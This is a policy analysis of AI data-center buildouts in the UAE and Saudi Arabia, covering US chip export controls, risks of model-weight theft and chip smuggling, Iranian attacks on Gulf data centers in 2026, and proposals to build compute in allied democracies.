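No part of Stargate UAE was running on November 18, 2026, when Epoch AI last updated its page. Workers began clearing land in June 2025, and two buildings were partly complete by November 2025. Epoch AI projects that these will supply the first 200 MW in December 2026 and that the site will reach 1 GW around January 2028. But its latest satellite image is a year old, and the projected dates depend on assumptions about how fast G42 builds. After the Iranian attacks of 2026, Emirati officials began to reconsider the layout of the later phases.

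### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia's plans are as large as the UAE's but mostly at an earlier stage. Humain, the state-backed AI company, has chosen a contractor for the infrastructure of a 6 GW campus, according to MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026). MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reported that the two companies have begun building the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW at Oxagon, an industrial city on the Red Sea. They expect to open it in 2028, according to Eastmoney's *沙特主权财富基金PIF旗下Humain启动百兆瓦级数据中心建设* (2026). In October 2026 Humain was still inviting bids to build another 100 MW in Riyadh, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026).

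Smaller sites are due to get chips sooner. In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced a program of about 27,000 chips and up to 84 MW, starting before the end of the year. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 MW of this is for an American customer, which Humain did not name. The customer could be a cloud company serving Saudi users or an AI developer short of compute at home, and only the developer's use might count as offshoring.

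The Saudi project that looks most like offshoring is a 500 MW data center for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which trains frontier models and had trouble getting grid power in Memphis. Musk announced the Saudi site in November 2025, during Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to Washington. A year later, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) still described the site in the future tense.

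The circumstances of that announcement suggest other motives as well. On November 19, 2025, Musk and Nvidia's chief executive joined Trump and the crown prince at an investment forum. Humain said the same day that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, and within hours the Commerce Department approved a first batch. Saudi money, American diplomacy and Nvidia's sales were all part of the same visit, so it is hard to tell how much xAI's need for power mattered.

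Saudi Arabia, too, has to build grid infrastructure for its data centers. In November 2026 Humain signed two loan agreements with a state infrastructure fund. One provides up to $293 million for chips that would use about 25 MW, and the other up to $373 million for substations, power lines and grid connections for as much as 1 GW. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), a minor source, interprets this as a sign that the kingdom is short of timely grid connections. The same shortage holds up many American projects, although a state that owns both the lender and the borrower may find it easier to solve.

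### American control of the chips

Gulf companies need American chips, and the US government decides when they can have them. An *export license* is its permission to ship advanced chips to a given country or buyer. The main approvals so far are these:

| Date | Buyer | What Washington allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Under President Biden | Microsoft, for the UAE | Equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s |
| September 2025 | Microsoft, for the UAE | Equivalent of 60,400 more A100s |
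| November 19, 2025 | G42 | Equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s |
| November 19, 2025 | Humain | Equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s |
| July 10, 2026 | UAE government and approved companies, including G42 | AI chips without individual licenses |

The GB300 is several times faster than the A100, which dates from 2020, so the units are not comparable. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the November approvals conditional on security and reporting requirements.

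These quantities of chips were small compared with what the data centers could hold and what the companies wanted. CSIS estimated that Microsoft's three Emirati data centers could hold nearly 100,000 H100s. By September 2025, Microsoft's permission for the whole country covered the equivalent of only 81,900 A100s, which are much slower than H100s. Humain's 35,000 chips were less than 6% of the 600,000 it wanted.

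G42's allowance of 35,000 chips was also too small to fill the 200 MW first phase of Stargate UAE. At about 3 kilowatts per chip, the rate implied by Humain's latest plan, those chips would use about 110 MW. This comparison is rough, since the chips may differ and American partners can bring in their own. Epoch AI notes reports of a larger agreement, under which G42 or Oracle could acquire 100,000 advanced chips a year.

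G42 was well into construction of the Stargate UAE data center in October 2025, while the American export rules were still undefined, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025). But the site needed chips to produce any compute, so Washington could still decide when it would become useful and how quickly it could grow. Emirati officials complained to the CSIS researchers that American requirements kept changing, and a Microsoft representative told the researchers that Huawei was using the delays to win back business.

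Washington's stated reasons for its approvals have little to do with American power supply. The Biden administration hoped that conditional access to superior American technology would draw countries such as the UAE away from China. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) describes the Trump administration's policy as "Compute Diplomacy" and traces it to the president's Gulf visit. When the Commerce Department lifted the license requirement in July 2026, it cited the UAE's help in the war against Iran and its trade with and investment in the United States (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The UAE's ambassador had similarly linked the November 2025 approval to Emirati investment in American data centers and energy (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*).

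These reasons, and Nvidia's interest in the sales, would have applied equally if American permits took a week. CSIS estimates that chips cost $20–24 billion per gigawatt, so filling the 5 GW campus would bring chipmakers $100–120 billion.

Chip sales could still displace American data centers if Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, since each chip that goes to Abu Dhabi is one an American site might have used. Faster permits would increase this competition for chips because more American sites would be ready for them. But if American companies already own chips they cannot power, as CSIS has claimed, the chips going to the Gulf would otherwise sit idle, and slow building at home would be sending compute abroad.

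Washington could tighten the supply of chips again. The July rule lets G42 buy freely for at least nine months, according to The Jerusalem Post. In November 2026, members of Congress were pressing to add new chip controls to the annual defense bill. Hancock reports that Gulf governments worried about slower approvals after a change of leadership at Nvidia.

### How much faster power explains

The best evidence for offshoring is the companies' own testimony that power and speed mattered in choosing where to build. Microsoft and other leading cloud and AI companies told CSIS researchers that nearly all of them would find the UAE at least as attractive as the United States, particularly for building gigawatt-scale data centers quickly. The four attractions CSIS identified for Microsoft were plentiful energy, fast and cheap construction, local customers, and access to markets in poorer countries.

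The companies said, however, that this would hold only if Washington kept approving chip licenses quickly. Several of them wanted those licenses, which gave them a reason to praise the UAE to visiting Washington experts. The Emirati embassy helped arrange some of the meetings, and the UAE government paid travel costs for some of the visitors, though CSIS paid for the research. A company that finds two countries equally attractive may well build in both.

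The UAE appeared to have power to offer. CSIS used a forecast by the consultancy PwC that the country would be able to generate 26.6 GW in 2030 and use 21.2 GW, leaving 5.4 GW spare. The full campus would take nearly all of that. The surplus is also a yearly average, so less would be available on summer afternoons, when air conditioners are running. By October 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) had reported that the campus could use as much power as a quarter of current Emirati demand. The first gigawatt would fit easily within the surplus PwC forecast, but the other four would probably need new power plants.

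The Gulf's advantage in construction is less certain. Khazna, G42's data-center company, announced in October 2024 that it would build Microsoft's 100 MW site in Ajman in 15 to 18 months for $272 million. Epoch AI now gives the site's opening date as December 2026, more than two years after the announcement. The announced price was only $2.7 million per megawatt, which is hard to reconcile with Khazna's own average of $8–12 million for a group of new sites. American data centers cost $10–11 million per megawatt, so building at Khazna's average cost would save little or nothing.

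Gulf money is another reason to build in the region, and it is hard to separate from electric power. Emirati leaders held investment talks with Sam Altman about a $7 trillion plan to expand AI infrastructure worldwide, including in the Middle East. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed a series of agreements in Abu Dhabi in November 2026, while funds in the region were reportedly discussing a financing round of $20–30 billion. A company that needs that much capital has good reason to put a data center where its investors want one, even if it could get all the power it needs in Texas.

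This complicates Transformer's account of Altman's earlier talks about Emirati data centers, which is still the strongest piece of evidence that a Gulf site might have replaced an American one. Altman may have been looking for electricity, money or both. OpenAI turned to American sites after officials in Washington objected, then joined a campus in Abu Dhabi after President Trump endorsed it in May 2025. Trump did not order faster federal permits for data centers until two months later.

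## Whether computing in the Gulf is a security risk

The fourth premise, that compute in the Gulf is less secure and harder for the United States to govern, covers several largely unrelated risks. For example, building a data center in Texas instead of Abu Dhabi would greatly reduce the risk from Iranian drones but might do much less to protect a model from Chinese hackers.

### Theft of model weights

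The Institute for Progress argues that thieves are less likely to attack an American data center and less likely to succeed if they do. It says US intelligence agencies have more resources and expertise than their counterparts elsewhere, deter attackers better, and have the authority to respond to attacks on sites inside the country. Two researchers made a similar argument to Transformer in 2024, and one, Konstantin Pilz, said it would be "a lot easier" for China to steal models that companies trained abroad.

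Nobody has measured the difference in security between Gulf and American data centers. The institute itself calls American AI developers and data-center operators "ill-equipped" to stop sophisticated attackers, and its examples are thefts from American companies. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole information about the design of its technology. A Chinese group obtained a Microsoft cryptographic key that gave access to the email of senior US officials. In March 2024 prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with trying to pass AI hardware secrets to two Chinese companies.

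The Institute for Progress describes the gap with a five-level security scale from RAND. The first level stops amateurs with up to $1,000 to spend, and the fifth might stop a top state agency spending $1 billion on one operation. The institute wants the next generation of clusters to reach the fourth level, which is enough to defeat such agencies' routine operations. It thinks companies will probably need government help to do that.

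How much a data center's location adds to the risk of model theft depends on how the thief gets in. Someone working over the internet can attack a server in Abu Dhabi or Texas without traveling to either. Location matters more if the thief needs to enter the building or recruit a technician, and it matters most if the host government wants the model. The UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, controls G42, which is building the Abu Dhabi campus. If his government decided to copy a model, the local police would not stop it.

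In *Global Compute and National Security*, Egan (2025) recommends keeping frontier training in the United States and its closest allies while supplying other partners with less powerful compute. That would keep unreleased models out of the Gulf. It would protect released models less, because a data center needs a copy of a model's weights to answer users' requests. If a company serves its best model from Abu Dhabi, a thief could steal the weights there, wherever the model was trained.

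The amount of computing at stake in the Gulf also looks smaller than it did in 2025. After the May announcement, an unnamed US official indicated that the most powerful training site of 2029 could be in the UAE, according to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf*. But OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, is larger than Stargate UAE will be when G42 finishes it.

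### Chinese access to the chips

China could also gain from Gulf data centers without stealing a model, if dealers smuggled the chips there. A source told Reuters in February 2025 that organized smugglers were moving AI chips to China from Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. Huawei and Alibaba Cloud both operate in the UAE.

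The most serious allegation is that G42 passed technology to Huawei, and that China then used it to improve two of its air-to-air missiles, the PL-15 and PL-17. The allegation comes from a 2022 US intelligence assessment, which the Financial Times reported on in October 2025. Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) recounts the report and G42's response that the allegation is "false and defamatory". The Biden administration had considered putting G42 on its trade blacklist.

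G42 has since promised to cut its ties with Chinese suppliers and to avoid any company on the US export-control list. Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee doubt that the break was complete. They cite reporting that G42 tried to hide its Chinese holdings by moving them to a new investment firm. They also point out that Sheikh Tahnoon invested in a cryptocurrency company belonging to the Trump family, and that G42's chief executive joined the cryptocurrency company's board. The source is partisan, but the conflict of interest it describes is a reason to make the safeguards public.

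Chips are probably harder to smuggle out of a large data center than out of a dealer's warehouse, because a chip in a working cluster has a paying customer who will notice when it disappears. Smuggling also matters less for chips that China can buy legally. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, used to presume that it would deny licenses to sell certain AI chips to China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review. But the newer GB300s that Washington has approved for G42 and Humain remain off limits to China.

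Renting chips is harder to stop than smuggling them, because the chips never move. In 2024 Pilz worried that a Gulf company could sell Chinese customers time on its chips, or train a model for them and send it over. American rules deal mainly with who receives the hardware. In May 2026 the bureau confirmed that any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs a license for advanced chips, even if they are delivered to the UAE, according to Mondaq. That should catch Chinese firms that buy servers through foreign subsidiaries, a gap that had worried US officials, but not those that rent from an approved Emirati company, because they receive no hardware.

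### The conditions on chip exports

Washington's main safeguard against these risks has been its power to attach conditions to chips. In 2023 it extended its chip controls to 43 more countries, many of them in the Middle East. The Microsoft–G42 investment of April 2024 came with what Microsoft called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, this binding agreement is between the two companies, not their governments. It covers security, trade compliance and responsible use of AI. Later in 2024 the Commerce Department opened a program that let foreign data centers get chips more easily if they first met its security standards.

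The Biden administration's *diffusion rule* of January 2025 went much further. It sorted countries into three tiers. Some could buy chips freely, countries of concern could not buy them at all, and a middle group that included the Gulf states faced caps on chips and strict requirements for data centers. Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply. On May 13, two days before President Trump unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus, his administration announced that it would rescind the rule, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026).

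The rule's worldwide license requirement was still in the regulations in July 2026, but the bureau didn't enforce it for most countries. It enforced the requirement for the UAE, which was on an older list of countries that raise concerns about missile technology. G42 therefore needed licenses, and in October 2025 it was still waiting for new ones while Washington approved exports to American companies in the UAE. G42 argued that its safeguards gave "verifiable assurance" against diversion, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. Washington granted the licenses in November, with security and reporting requirements that Soliman urged the Commerce Department to publish.

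After a joint meeting in March 2026, the State Department promised the UAE continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance". It also praised the Regulated Technology Environment, the system G42 was already running to handle controlled technology. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) adds that G42 and its American partners were exploring a "common operating picture", a military term for a single shared view of events.

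The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the rule now in force, exempts the most important buyers from needing licenses: Emirati government agencies, G42, its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI). Other Emirati buyers, including state-owned corporations, still need a license or must apply to join the list. Approval for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027, and they will have to apply to keep it unless they have become American companies by then. By September officials were discussing American ownership of G42, according to The Next Web. Saudi Arabia has no such exemption, so Humain still needs licenses.

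| Measure | What Washington or the companies announced | What the announcement left out |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–G42 agreement, April 2024 | A binding agreement to follow security and trade rules | The detailed terms |
| Diffusion rule, January 2025 | Country tiers, chip caps and data-center requirements | Little, but Washington withdrew it before companies had to comply |
| G42 and Humain licenses, November 2025 | Security and reporting requirements | The requirements themselves |
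| UAE rule, July 2026 | Approved buyers and G42's expiry date | Any security standard for G42's data centers |

The public knows very little about enforcement. The bureau keeps an export control officer in the UAE and says it works closely with Emirati authorities to monitor sensitive goods, but the July rule contains no figures for inspections or violations. Older restrictions on dangerous uses and users still apply, but Washington no longer reviews each shipment in advance, so it has lost a regular chance to ask questions and to refuse. Conditions in the November licenses may not cover chips that G42 now buys without a license. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, find it unclear what the United States got in return.

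### Whether refusing chips would help China

Defenders of these sales usually argue that if Washington refuses, Gulf governments will buy from Huawei instead, and the United States will lose both the business and its say over how they use the technology. CSIS describes the UAE as one of several "swing states" that take no side between the United States and China. The Trump administration has argued that blanket restrictions drive such states toward Chinese suppliers, and Egan warns that relying too heavily on restrictions could alienate allies.

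This argument is strong for cloud services and telephone networks, where Huawei is a real competitor, but much weaker for gigawatt data centers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that China made between 1% and 4% as many AI chips as the United States in 2025, and they expect 1–2% in 2026. With so few chips for its own AI companies, China could hardly fill a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi.

The record so far suggests that selling chips with conditions works better than refusing to sell them or selling them freely. G42 promised to drop its Chinese suppliers when it needed American licenses, and the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for chips. But Washington has given up, until April 2027, much of the leverage that produced those promises.

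### Oversight and leverage

The Institute for Progress also warns that if companies train powerful models abroad, the United States will have less oversight of how they develop the models and who uses them. A host government can set its own rules on safety and copyright and decide who may use the chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that the host government can tax the operator, require local partners and press for a transfer of know-how, because a company that has invested billions in a site cannot easily leave. They are also concerned that Gulf governments want AI for surveillance and social control.

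They compare hosting compute with membership of OPEC, the oil exporters' group. Even a single-digit percentage of the world's supply would give a country leverage if it could credibly threaten to switch it off. Epoch AI expects AI data centers to draw more than 100 GW worldwide by 2030, so the 5 GW Abu Dhabi campus, if finished, would account for just under 5%.

But carrying out the threat would hurt the host government. The UAE controls the land and the electricity, while the United States controls the supply of new chips, and owners replace their chips every few years. A host government that cut off its American customers could expect to receive no more chips. American companies also remain subject to American law when they build abroad, so Washington could regulate a model that OpenAI trained in Abu Dhabi. It has much less power over a model that G42 trains for itself, which may be one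 reason for wanting G42 to become American.

### The 2026 attacks

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026. Iran answered American and Israeli airstrikes by firing missiles and drones at Gulf countries that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted six months later, according to a Reuters investigation that The Straits Times carried on September 11.

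In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and included a map of the site, captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two of Reuters' sources confirmed the location, near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has targeted during the war.

Emirati officials began reviewing their plans soon after the first attacks. Four of Reuters' six sources said the 5 GW project would now probably become a network of data centers across the country instead of a single campus. Officials are considering putting some of it underground, and the most sensitive facilities, such as those holding military data, inside mountains. The redesign includes equipment to intercept and jam drones and missiles. The first gigawatt is likely to stay where it is, with some added protection.

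G42 told Reuters that the project was progressing as planned and that its details were "subject to continuous review" for security and resilience. Both accounts could be true if G42 was referring to the first phase. Reuters could not find out how close officials were to a final plan or how that plan would affect costs and timing.

A Gulf location adds far more to the risk of attack than to the risk of theft. Iran has shown that it can hit data centers in the Gulf, and no data center in Texas has suffered a comparable attack. A strike could destroy billions of dollars of chips and the compute they would have supplied, though it would not give anyone a model, and a careful company keeps copies of its weights elsewhere. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteenfold, to $5 million for every $100 million insured. At that rate, fully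 insuring the $30 billion first phase would cost $1.5 billion. Insurers have also reduced the amount of cover they will sell.

Splitting up the campus would make it harder to destroy but less useful for training. A delay at one site holds up the whole training run, and distance makes the problem worse. Companies can partly manage this, as Google did when it trained Gemini Ultra across several data centers. Still, scattered sites suit inference better than the largest training runs, so the later phases look less like a substitute for a frontier training campus in the United States.

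Leading proponents of the offshoring argument built their case on dangers other than military attack. When the Institute for Progress set out the security benefits of building at home in 2024, it described theft by countries with strong hackers, such as China. Transformer's article of the same year covered theft, smuggling, remote access and lost influence, but not missiles. The war has given them a better reason to worry about the Gulf than those they had offered. Carnegie's researchers included military attack among the Gulf's risks in June 2026, after it had already happened.

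### Building in allied democracies

Even if the Gulf is too risky, the United States could still build some data centers in other countries. Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a loose coalition of democracies that would share the work. Canada would contribute hydroelectric power, northern Europe would contribute wind and cool air, and Australia would contribute sunshine. Members would speed up one another's investment reviews and agree on security standards for data centers. Washington would give them preferential access to chips, much as the diffusion rule did for close allies, but would negotiate the terms with them.

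They still think the United States should work with the Gulf, but not depend on it. They also doubt that the region has enough electricity. The Gulf countries together generated about 800 terawatt-hours in 2023, compared with 4,300 in the United States. Running constantly, the 5 GW Abu Dhabi project would use about 44 terawatt-hours a year, more than 5% of the Gulf total.

A coalition would reduce the physical danger and the risk of a hostile host, but it would not fully answer the institute's argument about theft, because American agencies have less freedom to act in Finland than in Ohio. Egan's choice of Australia and the United Kingdom as frontier partners is easier to defend against that argument, since both already share advanced military technology with the United States under the AUKUS security pact.

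The larger difficulty is that, by Carnegie's own estimates, most of the coalition builds more slowly than the United States and would need to speed up its own permitting and grid connections before it could host much of the computing. In the meantime, some members may seek money from the Gulf. France is already pursuing a data-center venture worth more than $30 billion with the UAE, and MGX, the Abu Dhabi fund that invested in OpenAI's American sites, is backing it.
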